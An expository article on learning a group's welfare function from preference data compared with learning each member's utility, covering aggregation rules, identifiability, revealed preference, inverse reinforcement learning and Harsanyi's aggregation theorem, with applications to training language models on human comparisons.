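# Learning a group's welfare function from preferences, compared with learning individual utilities

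## Two learning problems: each person's utility, or the welfare of the group

Social choice theory studies how a group turns its members' preferences into a joint decision. Much of the theory assumes that these preferences are known, but in practice someone has to learn them from votes, purchases, auction bids or answers to questions. One can learn each member's preferences and then combine them, or estimate how good each outcome is for the group without working out what each member wants. Economists have long studied both approaches. Computer scientists took them up more recently, partly because AI developers now train language models on large numbers of human judgements about which of two answers is better, and the people judging disagree.

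### Three people and a plot of land

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines share a plot and can put a playground, a workshop or a garden on it. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for one person, with higher numbers for the outcomes that person prefers. A *welfare function* gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the group, and it gets that number from the members' utilities. The formula that does the combining is the *aggregation rule*. With uᵢ(x) for the utility of person i from outcome x, and n people, three rules come up again and again:

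- Sum: W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)
- Nash product: W(x) = u₁(x) × u₂(x) × … × uₙ(x)
- Minimum: W(x) = the smallest of u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x)

Dividing the sum by n gives *average utility*, or utilitarian welfare, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum. The Nash product makes sense only for positive utilities, and it favours outcomes in which utilities are both high and even. The minimum depends only on the utility of the worst-off person.

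| | Playground | Workshop | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Omar | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Ines | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sum | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| Nash product | 90 | 126 | 80 |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each rule picks a different winner from the same nine numbers. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on bargaining between powerful AI systems, lists two-party variants of all three rules. Its versions of the product and the minimum first subtract what each party would get if talks broke down, so they apply to gains from agreement.

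Terminology varies across the literature. In the textbook chapter *Aggregation*, a "social welfare function" maps everyone's rankings of the alternatives to a group ranking, without using utilities. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) uses a separate term, "social welfare functional", for a rule that maps the members' utility functions to a group ranking. It also cites a theorem that connects such rules to the welfare functions described above: under certain axioms, each rule has a function W of the members' utilities such that an outcome with a higher W ranks strictly higher.

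### What an observer gets to see

An observer sees only people's behaviour, not the table itself. The simplest kind of behaviour is a *pairwise comparison*, a person's answer to which of two outcomes they prefer. For example, Ines says she would rather have the garden than the playground. Her answer shows which one she prefers, but not how strongly.

Purchases give some information about how strong a preference is, because they come with prices. If Ruth buys three trays of seedlings at €4 each and only two at €5, the third tray is worth between €4 and €5 to her. But sales records often show only the total that all customers bought. Auction bids are also sums of money, but a bidder who must pay her own bid has good reason to offer less than the item is worth to her. How much less depends on what she expects her rivals to do, so inferring values from bids requires a model of how bidders behave.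 The standard model assumes *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

All of this assumes that behaviour tracks preference. *Aggregation* calls the gap between them the inversion problem and gives the example of a smart pantry that records someone eating crisps whenever they are available. The person may well prefer healthier food and be eating crisps out of habit, and no amount of pantry data can show whether this is so.

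Even someone who answers sincerely may answer the same question differently on Tuesday. A *random utility model* allows for this by supposing that each choice maximises a fixed utility plus a random term. The chance of choosing A over B then depends on the difference between the two utilities:

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

Here F is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1 that equals one half when the difference is zero. The *Bradley–Terry model* is the case in which F is the logistic function, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If we use the numbers in the table without rescaling them, Ruth would choose the playground over the workshop about 95% of the time (a difference of 3), and Ines would choose the garden over the workshop about 88% of the time (a difference of 2).

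That randomness is noise in one person's answers, whereas *heterogeneity* means lasting differences between people's utilities. The two can look the same in pooled data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that splits evenly into two strongly opposed camps, because both produce a 50:50 split. Asking everyone the same question twice would distinguish them, since indifferent people contradict themselves half the time and committed people hardly ever do.

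### Three tasks that share a name

Papers on "learning a welfare function" turn out to be about quite different jobs.

The most common task is to estimate the welfare of outcomes under a fixed aggregation rule. The analyst decides in advance that welfare means, say, the sum of utilities, and wants to learn the totals 20, 16 and 13, or at least their order. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study this problem for leaderboards of language models. They want to rank the models by average utility across users and tasks, and they explicitly take no position on whether average utility is the right target.

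Learning the aggregation rule itself runs almost the other way. Suppose a council official knows all nine utilities and picks the workshop. What does she think welfare is? Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study this with a family of rules, the power means. With equal weight on each person the formula is

Mₚ(x) = ((u₁(x)^p + … + uₙ(x)^p) / n)^(1/p)

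At p = 1 the formula gives average utility. At p = 0, where it needs a separate definition, it gives the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes exactly as the Nash product does. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. Learning the rule therefore means learning p, plus a weight for each person if the official does not count everyone equally. With equal weights, the single decision to choose the workshop over both alternatives restricts p to between roughly −2.3 and 0.24, which excludes the sum and the minimum. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the same family, but there the analyst picks p and then looks for a voting rule that performs well under it.

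Learning an official's welfare function still requires individual utilities. Pardeshi and colleagues take every person's utility as an input and try to learn how a decision maker combines them. Their motivating case is the thousands of decisions American health officials made during the Covid-19 pandemic. To infer which welfare function the officials were maximising, someone would first have to supply the utility of each closure or mandate to each group of people.

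The last task is to bound how far an observed outcome falls short of the best one. Suppose the workshop has already been built. Measured by the sum of utilities, it achieves 16 out of a possible 20, or 80%, but an observer without the table cannot compute that. She may still be able to prove that it achieves at least, say, half of the best possible welfare under every set of utilities consistent with what she has seen. Halpern and colleagues describe such a calculation for language models trained on comparisons. It finds the worst ratio between the best possible welfare and the welfare of what the trained model does, across all the utility profiles that could have produced the data. The result is a guarantee about one choice, and it can hold even when the observer does not know which outcome would have been better.

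### Three things "easier" can mean

A claim that welfare is easier to learn than individual utilities could mean that welfare can be determined from data that don't determine the utilities, that learning it takes less data, or that it takes less computation.

A quantity is *identifiable* if an unlimited supply of a given kind of data would determine it. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) puts this in a testable form by calling a property of a population identifiable when any two populations that produce identical responses also share that property. A property is therefore not identifiable if two populations can differ in it yet answer every available question in the same proportions, and adding more respondents does not solve this problem.

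*Sample complexity* is the number of observations needed to estimate something to a stated accuracy with a stated probability. It can be large even when the quantity is identifiable. Ge and colleagues show that in their model two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences in the population. They also say that learning it this way has a higher sample complexity than asking each person more questions. For a welfare rule, Pardeshi and colleagues find that when the official's weights are known, the number of her pairwise judgements needed to learn p grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. Going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles it. When the weights are also unknown, the number of judgements grows slightly faster than the number of people, so the same increase multiplies it by more than a thousand.

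The same rule-learning problem that needs few judgements is still awkward to solve computationally. The fitting error is non-convex in p and the weights, so a program that improves its guess step by step can stop at an answer that is not the best one. Pardeshi and colleagues work around this by using the fact that the problem is better behaved when p is held fixed, and they test the resulting algorithm on simulated data and on records from a food-distribution charity. A result about one of the three senses of "easier" may not hold for the others, and authors do not always say which sense they mean.

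### The claim, and what it depends on

Welfare is W(x) = g(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)), where g is the aggregation rule. Because g combines many utilities into one number, many different utility profiles (complete lists of everyone's utilities) give the same welfare. If Ruth's utilities for the playground, workshop and garden were instead 7, 5 and 4, Omar's 7, 6 and 5, and Ines's 6, 5 and 4, the sums would still be 20, 16 and 13, even though Ines would now like the playground most instead of least.

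Recovering individual utilities requires data that distinguish every utility profile from every other, while recovering welfare only requires data that distinguish profiles with different welfare. Once the rule that combines utilities into welfare is fixed, data that identify the full profile also identify welfare, provided the utilities are on a scale that allows comparison between people. Data can also identify welfare without identifying the full profile, and in those cases learning welfare directly can take less data.

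Learning a group's average utility can require estimating far fewer numbers than learning each person's utility. In the model of Ge and colleagues, each outcome has a list of measured features, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. Average utility then depends only on the average weights. With a million people and a hundred features, there are a hundred average weights to learn instead of a hundred million individual weights, and one comparison per person is enough to identify the averages.

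But the claim holds only under certain conditions, and most of the disagreement in the literature is about them. One condition concerns the aggregation rule. The two profiles for the plot of land are interchangeable under the sum, but under the Nash product the workshop wins in one and the playground in the other, so an estimator for the product has to distinguish them. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that one comparison per person does not identify the *spread* of utilities, so it cannot support a welfare function that penalises inequality.

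Another condition is the form of the data and the assumptions that come with it. Aiyer and Shao start from the result that one comparison per person can fail to identify even the outcome with the highest average utility, however many people take part. This is compatible with the finding about average weights because the two results rest on different models. Ge and colleagues assume that utilities are linear in the features, that every person's weight vector has the same length, and that the data collector can pose a comparison in any direction of the feature space. Aiyer and Shao allow any bounded utilities and assume Bradley–Terry noise in the answers. Anyone who wants to rely on the finding about average weights has to defend Ge and colleagues' assumptions for the population at hand, which seems hard to do for real users of a language model.

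The remaining condition is how the welfare estimate will be used. If the neighbours only want to pick the best of three options by the sum, their estimate of the playground's total could be 3 points too low and they would still choose correctly. Errors matter much more when a language model is trained against the estimate. Halpern and colleagues give the standard formula, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e raised to the product of the estimated score gap and the optimisation strength. If the estimate wrongly scores the worse answer 0.1 higher, training at strength 1 raises the odds of that answer over the better one by about a tenth, and training at strength 50 multiplies them by nearly 150.

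## What it takes to recover one person's utility from choices

Learning a group's welfare directly is worthwhile only if learning each member's utility is harder, so the comparison starts with how hard it is to learn one person's utility. How much would Ines have to reveal before an observer could work out her three numbers for the plot of land?

### An order, and sometimes a scale

As long as Ines only chooses between definite outcomes, her choices show how she ranks them but not how much she prefers one to another. Utilities of 5, 3 and 1 lead to the same choices as utilities of 100, 99 and 0, however many questions she answers.

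Choices between lotteries reveal more. Suppose Ines can have either the workshop for certain or a coin toss that decides between the garden and the playground. If she is indifferent between these options and judges lotteries by their expected utility, her utility for the workshop is halfway between her utilities for the garden and the playground. By varying the odds until she is indifferent, an observer can locate the utility of any outcome she ranks between two reference outcomes. Her choices don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale, because u(x) and any positive affine transformation of it, a·u(x) + b with a > 0, lead to the same choices among lotteries. For example, Ines would make the same choices with utilities of 5, 3 and 1 as with 50, 30 and 10 or with 4, 2 and 0.

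John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility. Real people often break these axioms, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities among the known departures. If Ines treats a 50% chance of the garden as 40%, she values the coin toss at 2.6 instead of 3. She therefore takes the workshop, and the observer overestimates the workshop's utility. An observer can also estimate a utility scale from repeated noisy answers, since under the Bradley–Terry model the frequency of an answer depends on the utility gap between the options. But any error in the noise model then becomes an error in the scale.

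### What a shopping record can show

Most records of real choices are purchases. Economists interpret them using *revealed preference*, the idea that a shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another likes the basket she bought at least as much as the other.

*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a pair of purchases that no sensible utility function can explain. Suppose Omar spends €12 on 4 kg of rice and 4 kg of beans when rice costs €2 a kilo and beans cost €1. Later the prices swap, and he spends €12 on 2 kg of rice and 5 kg of beans. At the old prices the new basket would have cost €9, so he could have bought it and had money left over, which means he must strictly prefer the old basket. But at the new prices the old basket would have cost exactly €12, so he must like the new one at least as much, which contradicts that strict preference.

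The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out circles like this one, of any length. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. The function his proof constructs is always concave, which means that extra units add less and less utility. So no finite set of purchases can refute the assumption of diminishing returns.

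Choices that pass the test still fit many utility functions. Suppose Omar's first basket had been 3.8 kg of rice and 4.4 kg of beans, which also costs €12. At the later prices it would have cost €12.60, more than he spent, so his choices would no longer contradict each other. They would show that he prefers this basket to 2 kg of rice with 5 kg of beans, and also to 10 kg of beans alone. Utility functions that fit his purchases could still rank those last two baskets either way. Another purchase might show which he prefers, but each purchase only shows that he prefers one basket to the others he could have afforded that day, so any finite record leaves some pairs of baskets unranked.

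Real shoppers often fail the test. Chen and colleagues show that, for most standard measures of fit, these shoppers usually have no best-fitting utility function, because for every candidate another fits slightly better. Chen and colleagues therefore compare baskets without picking a function. One basket is "robustly preferred" to another if every utility function that fits better than some level ranks it at least as high. They use this with American supermarket data to work out how much more of other drinks each household would need to make up for 25% less soda.

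### From fitting old purchases to predicting new ones

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2022) compares a shopper who passes the test on ten purchases to a student who guesses every answer on a ten-question exam and passes. Ten purchases may be too few to detect an irrational shopper.

The utilities from Afriat's construction are also a poor basis for prediction. The construction fits every consistent record, so its fit to one person's purchases is little evidence about the next purchase. *Learning from revealed preference* (Beigman and Vohra, 2006) proves that the class of all demand functions, which assign a basket to each combination of prices and budget, has unbounded complexity. No finite number of purchases can therefore guarantee accurate forecasts, even with unlimited computing power. The paper also identifies restricted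 classes that can be learned from finite data, for instance under a condition that bounds how far demand can jump.

Gauthier and colleagues use a restriction of this kind, assuming that demand changes by at most L times the change in prices and income. For a fixed list of goods, the number of purchases an analyst needs then grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the error the analyst accepts and δ is the chance of missing that target. The number can still be very large when there are many goods. A function of twenty prices can have something like (1/ε)^20 separate bumps of height ε, and a purchase near one bump gives no information about the others. The analyst also has to know L, which may be hard to determine in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems as primarily existence results.

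### Halving the arc

Assuming a formula for the utility function cuts the cost sharply. Suppose Ruth judges flats only by floor area and quiet, and her utility is a weighted sum:

u = w₁ × area + w₂ × quiet

Doubling both weights changes none of her choices, so her choices depend only on the direction of the pair (w₁, w₂), which is an angle on a 360-degree circle. When she compares two flats, her answer shows which side of a line through the centre her direction lies on, leaving 180 degrees. If the observer picks the next pair of flats so that the new line halves the remaining arc, 90 degrees remain. After k answers chosen this way, the arc is 360/2^k degrees wide, or about 0.35 degrees after ten.

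With d attributes the circle becomes a sphere in d dimensions, and a counting argument gives a minimum for any method of questioning. Let ε be the error the observer accepts, as an angle in radians. All directions within ε of one guess form a cap that covers a fraction of at most ε^(d−1) of the sphere. A list of guesses that comes within ε of every direction therefore needs at least (1/ε)^(d−1) entries. Since k yes-or-no answers can single out at most 2^k entries,

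2^k ≥ (1/ε)^(d−1), and so k ≥ (d − 1) log₂(1/ε)

That is roughly d log(1/ε) answers. An observer can come close to this bound by running the two-attribute search d − 1 times, pairing each attribute in turn with one the person is known to care about. For a hundred attributes and an error of 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree), the bound is about 660 answers per person, or 660 million for a million people.

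Halving the arc with every comparison requires choosing which flats to compare. If Ruth compares random pairs, most of the later lines miss the remaining arc and don't narrow it. The expected arc after k random comparisons is 360/(k + 1) degrees, or about 33 degrees after ten. It takes about a thousand random comparisons to narrow the arc as much as ten well-chosen ones.

Noise is another problem. The best question is always one where the remaining candidate utility functions rank two flats differently, and late in the search that means two flats Ruth likes almost equally. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if their utilities differ by 0.1, she picks the better flat only 52.5% of the time. An observer would have to ask her the same question about 1,100 times to be 95% sure that most of her answers favor the better flat, even assuming she treats each repeat as a fresh question.

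### Linear utility from purchases

The same contrast between chosen and unchosen questions appears in the theorems about shoppers. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) studies a buyer who can have up to one unit of each of d divisible goods and whose utility is a weighted sum of the amounts. Each day, new prices and a new budget are drawn from an unknown distribution. She buys the good with the highest value per euro until she has one unit of it, then the next, until her money is gone. If she buys more rice than beans, the ratio of her value for rice to her value for beans must be at least the ratio of their prices. The learner keeps the tightest upper and lower limits on this ratio for every pair of goods and predicts her purchases with any set of values that fits those limits.

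Zadimoghaddam and Roth prove that about d² ln(d²/δ)/δ purchases are enough for the learner, with probability at least 1 − δ, to predict correctly on all but a fraction δ of future days. They extend the method to goods with diminishing returns, provided that the value of a basket is still a sum over goods and each good's value curve doesn't bend too sharply. They also prove that the number of purchases must grow at least in proportion to d, but leave open whether it must grow as fast as d².

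*Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) shows that about d/ε purchases are enough to reach an error rate of ε, where d is the number of goods, and that no method can do much better. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a hundred goods and a 1% error rate would require about 10,000 purchases instead of a million.

An observer who can set the prices does far better still. Balcan and colleagues set the price of rice at €1, price everything except rice and beans out of reach, and give the buyer a budget too small to buy all of either. She spends it all on whichever good gives her more utility per euro. If she buys beans at €3, they are worth more than three times as much to her as rice, and the observer tries a higher price. This is the same halving search as before, and it recovers the weights exactly. If each weight takes n binary digits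 to write down, the search takes on the order of nd purchases. Since n digits give a precision of about 2^(−n), n corresponds to log(1/ε), and the total has the same form as the counting bound.

Balcan and colleagues repeat the analysis for other formulas. One of them, constant elasticity of substitution, has the same shape as the power mean, with quantities of goods in place of people's utilities. In the fixed-proportions case, goods are useful only in a set ratio, like flour and yeast. Up to constants and logarithms, their results are:

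| Form of utility | Purchases at random prices | Purchases at prices the observer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | d/ε | nd |
| Diminishing returns in up to κ straight pieces per good | κd/ε, with known piece lengths | nκd |
| Constant elasticity of substitution | d/ε, with known exponent | 2 |
| Fixed proportions | a constant number | 1 |

One or two purchases can be enough because a basket contains much more information than a yes or a no. For example, if a buyer wants goods in fixed proportions, her basket shows those proportions. All these numbers assume that the observer knows beforehand which kind of formula fits the buyer. If no weighted sum describes her exactly, Balcan and colleagues can still get within ε of the best weighted sum's error rate, but the number of purchases they need grows with 1/ε².

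In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) assume no formula for utility. An experimenter offers someone more and more pairs of alternatives and looks for a preference that fits the answers. Total indifference fits any answers, since an indifferent person could pick either option every time. Their main condition, local strictness, excludes it by requiring that whenever x is at least as good as y, some alternative near x is strictly better than some alternative near y. Under that condition and some technical ones, the fitted preferences converge to the true one. If the person makes mistakes, the experimenter chooses the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. Preferences chosen this way also converge to the true one, as long as the person picks the better option more than half the time, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the error rate.

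Chambers and colleagues also prove rates of convergence. But Gauthier and colleagues point out that the number of answers needed may depend on the preference the experimenter is trying to learn, so it is hard to say in advance when to stop. The experimenter ends up with a ranking of the alternatives, which has a scale only if the alternatives include something like lotteries.

### Predicting choices without knowing the utility

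Both theorems about random prices guarantee good predictions, but not recovery of the utility function. Suppose rice always costs €1 and beans always cost €3, and Ruth always buys rice first. Any utility function in which beans are worth less than three times as much as rice predicts her purchases perfectly. Then the shop cuts the price of beans to €1.50. Ruth will switch to beans if she values them twice as much as rice, but stay with rice if she values the two equally. Her past purchases fit both possibilities equally well.

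This is acceptable for a shop that forecasts next week's sales at similar prices. It usually isn't for someone who wants to know whether a new tax or a new playground would make Ruth better off, because the recorded choices don't cover that situation. Even exact recovery gives only relative values for each person. Balcan and colleagues set each buyer's weights to add up to one, because doubling them all would change no purchase. An observer can therefore learn how much Ruth values beans relative to rice, but not whether either matters more to her than to Omar.

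### When goods interact

A weighted sum is only accurate if the value of a basket is the sum of the values of its parts. This fails for a left shoe and a right shoe, which are worth more as a pair than the sum of what each is worth alone. If m indivisible items can interact in any way, describing one person's utility takes a number for each of the 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles, which is about a billion numbers for 30 items.

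Choosing questions cleverly does not avoid this in general. Suppose a bundle of s items is worth s, except that each bundle of exactly 15 items may be worth either 15 or 14.5. Adding an item always makes a bundle better, so every such assignment is a reasonable utility function, and knowing the value of one 15-item bundle does not help predict the value of another. There are about 155 million of these bundles. By the counting argument, any scheme of yes-or-no questions needs at least that many answers in the worst case to determine all their values.

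Restricting the form of a utility function reduces the number of values needed to describe it. If someone values a bundle at the sum of its items' values but has no use for more than three items, then 30 item values and the number three describe her utility completely. Whether real buyers fit such a restriction depends on the goods. It seems plausible for hotel rooms in different cities and much less so for radio licences in neighbouring regions.

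### Goals or mistakes?

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer watches an agent act over time, rather than make separate choices, and looks for a reward function that the agent's behaviour maximises. The function assigns a number to each step, and the agent is assumed to maximise the total. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that this problem has degenerate solutions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every course of action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Total indifference causes the same difficulty for pairwise choices.

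Even after we rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, more than one reward function can fit the same choices. Suppose a cyclist rides from home to work over a bridge. If we add a reward of 5 for arriving at the bridge and a penalty of 5 for leaving it, the total for every route to work doesn't change. An observer therefore cannot tell from the cyclist's routes whether she enjoys reaching the bridge.

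Researchers usually allow for some error in the agent's behaviour. According to Tan and colleagues, the most common model in machine learning is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the chance of a choice c is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of c)

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with every utility difference multiplied by β. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more reliably. Her behaviour depends only on the product of β and the utility, so an observer cannot tell whether she has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has mild preferences and chooses carefully. Reversing the signs of both β and the utilities also leaves the product unchanged, so someone who reliably does what she thinks best behaves exactly like someone with the opposite goals who reliably does what she thinks worst.

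Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that the difficulty goes beyond this formula. Any behaviour can come from many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. Tan and colleagues report that Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simpler explanations does not exclude the perverse combinations, including the one in which people work against their own preferences. Simplicity gives little help because reversing both the goal and the way of pursuing it adds only a few words to the explanation.

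Several replies add information from outside the behaviour. One is to build known human biases into the model, but any list of biases will be incomplete, and a missing bias can lead to wrong inferences about goals. In 2019, Shah and colleagues proposed learning the biases and the preferences together from data. Tan and colleagues object that without some limit on the kinds of error people make, the learner may not find the right biases. They prefer to assume that people do reasonably well with limited time and attention, so that mistakes follow a pattern.

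Chambers and colleagues in effect make a simpler assumption when they require a person to choose the better option more than half the time. This excludes people who choose against their own preferences. The assumption is hard to dispute when Ines chooses between a garden and a playground, but it is riskier for questions about small probabilities, where most people may make the same mistake.

This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, whose claim is about what behaviour can establish without such assumptions. People routinely make these assumptions about each other and seem to do quite well with them, which is a decent reason for an observer to make them too. Learning the group's welfare directly doesn't avoid the problem, because an observer who might have everyone's utility reversed might also have the average reversed.

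### Borrowing answers from other people

The methods above learn each person's utilities from scratch, which is wasteful if people's tastes overlap. A table of utilities for 10,000 people and 1,000 films has ten million entries. But if five hidden features describe each film, and each person's score for a film is a weighted sum of those features, the whole table follows from 50,000 weights and 5,000 feature values, or 5.5 numbers per person instead of 1,000. Such a table is *low-rank*. Once many people's answers have revealed the features, a few answers from Ines can be enough to estimate her weights.

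Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025) work with a looser version in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*. A person's score can be any sufficiently smooth function of a few hidden features, which makes the table of scores approximately low-rank. Each person compares a random selection of pairs and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with her own scores. Fan and colleagues convert the table of scores into a table of choice probabilities, fit that to the answers with a penalty that favours low rank, and convert the result back into scores. They report that their method needs far fewer answers from each person than methods that estimate a ranking without pooling.

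Fan and colleagues' main advance is to bound the largest error in any single entry of the table. From this they derive measures of uncertainty for each person's scores and rankings, and for the group's. Earlier results for people with different tastes bounded the total error over the whole table, which can hide large errors for a few people. An average squared error of 0.01 could mean perfect scores for 99% of people and a squared error of 1 on every item for the other 1%. That may not matter much for the sum of utilities, but it could ruin an estimate of the minimum, which depends on a single person.

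The bound rests on assumptions that a real platform may not meet. People have to see random pairs, whereas a recommendation system shows them what it expects them to like. No one can have answered far fewer questions than the others. The model also doesn't fit anyone whose taste depends on something hardly anybody else cares about, and such a person will get scores that reflect other people's tastes. Comparisons don't reveal how much someone likes films overall, so Fan and colleagues set each person's average score to zero.

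Where the assumptions hold, learning individual utilities takes far fewer answers. With five known features, we only have to learn a direction in five dimensions for Ines, and the counting bound for an error of 0.01 radians falls from about 660 noiseless answers to about 27. That is still more than the single comparison per person that identifies the average weights in the model of Ge and colleagues, but a patient person could answer 27 questions in one short sitting.

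## Why knowing every utility does not yet give the group's welfare

Suppose an observer has asked enough questions to recover everyone's utility function exactly. She still can't add the functions up, because a person's choices don't determine the zero or the unit of their utility scale.

Ann and Bob share a flat with a spare room, which could become a study or a gym. Ann's utilities are 1 for the study and 0 for the gym, and Bob's are 0 and 2. The gym has the higher total, 2 to 1. Dividing Bob's utilities by 4 doesn't change any of his choices, even between lotteries, but it lowers the gym's total to 0.5, so the study now has the higher total. Asking Bob more about his own preferences can't settle which scale to use, because his answers would be the same under both.

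Someone has to judge how much Bob's gain from the gym matters compared with Ann's gain from the study. Economists call this an *interpersonal comparison of utility*. Which comparison is needed depends on the aggregation rule. Adding utilities requires a common unit but no common zero, because adding 5 to all of Bob's utilities raises every total by 5 and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Taking the minimum requires both, because it compares Ann's utility level with Bob's.

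### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument that group welfare must be a sum of utilities. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain, it has three premises:

- Expected utility ranks lotteries correctly for each person.
- The group's ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility, for some welfare function W.
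- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. This premise is called *ex-ante Pareto*.

It follows that W is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x), with every weight positive

Suppose Ann and Bob each receive a prize. The worst prize is nothing, which has utility 0 for each of them, and the best is a car, which has utility 1. Set the group's welfare W to 0 when both get nothing and to 1 when both get a car. Now suppose Ann gets a bicycle, which has utility a for her, and Bob gets a piano, which has utility b for him.

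Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both of them their prizes and tails gives them nothing. In the other, heads gives Ann her bicycle and Bob nothing, while tails gives Bob his piano and Ann nothing. Each person has a 50% chance of a prize either way, so by ex-ante Pareto the tosses are equally good for the group:

½ W(bicycle, piano) + ½ × 0 = ½ W(bicycle, nothing) + ½ W(nothing, piano)

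A bicycle with utility a is exactly as good for Ann as a chance a of the car. If Bob gets nothing in either case, ex-ante Pareto makes the two equally good for the group as well. So W(bicycle, nothing) = a × w, where w is the welfare when Ann gets a car and Bob gets nothing. In the same way W(nothing, piano) = b × v, where v is the welfare when Bob gets the car. Substituting both into the equation gives

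W(bicycle, piano) = w × a + v × b

The argument assumes that any combination of prizes is possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless in ethical theory, even where some combinations are impossible in practice.

The premises exclude the minimum and the Nash product. Suppose Ann and Bob can either have a utility of 4 each or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Both prefer the toss, because each expects 5 from it. But whichever way the coin lands, the minimum and the product are both 0, while without the toss the minimum is 4 and the product is 16. A group that maximised either one would therefore reject the option both members prefer. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a blog post about how an AI system should combine people's preferences, uses this kind of conflict to argue against giving the system a separate preference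 for equality.

### The weights

The premises don't determine w and v, because any positive weights satisfy all three. With the original utilities for the spare room, the gym gives higher welfare if the weights are 1 and 1, and the study does if they are 1 and ¼. Dividing Bob's weight by 4 has the same effect as dividing his utilities by 4, so the theorem only turns the problem of choosing units into the problem of choosing weights.

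d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, list further gaps. Harsanyi's original premise required only that the group be indifferent when everyone is, which allows weights of zero or even below zero. Ex-ante Pareto in its full form rules those out. The weights may also fail to be unique. If Ann and Bob rank all lotteries alike, then giving them equal weights and counting Ann three times as much as Bob lead to the same decisions.

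The economist Amartya Sen pointed out a more serious gap, which is that the weights can depend on the utilities. The theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences, so if Bob's tastes changed, everyone's weight could change without violating any premise. d'Aspremont and Mongin obtain fixed and equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which swapping two people's utility numbers leaves the group equally well off. That condition is attractive only if a utility of 5 means the same for Ann as for Bob. Their method also treats Bob's original utilities and those utilities divided by 4 as different inputs, so someone has to choose between them first.

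Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem assumes interpersonal comparisons or produces them. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Broome argued that it assumes them, while Richard Jeffrey argued that we can derive them from a group ranking we judge to be fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel that the theorem does neither. The derivation above seems to support this view, since w and v are properties of the group's ranking. An observer could infer the weights from that ranking if she already had it, but she is still trying to find it.

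Another of Harsanyi's theorems makes the comparison explicit. It evaluates outcomes by what a rational and sympathetic observer would choose if she had an equal chance of becoming Ann or Bob and would take on that person's tastes. She has to decide how being Ann with a study compares with being Bob with a gym. Her answer determines the weights, but another observer might answer differently.

### Objections to the theorem

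Sen also objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. They come from choices between lotteries, so they partly reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, it is about 3.2, although their total well-being is the same. Maximising total utility would therefore give priority to the worse off, which utilitarianism does not do. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen regarded the aggregation theorem as "primarily a representation theorem", meaning a mathematical result with little ethical content.

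Sen's objection relies on well-being having a precise quantity separate from utility, and *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by denying that it has one. Weymark, who had put Sen's objection into formal terms, concedes in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that he and Sen overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that some of Harsanyi's defenders rely on, but he still doesn't think their proposal succeeds as ethics. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that Sen is right about the theorem taken alone, but argue that it establishes a link between risk and inequality. If everyone counts alike and it is bad for a person to play double-or-quits with her well-being, then inequality in well-being is bad for the group.

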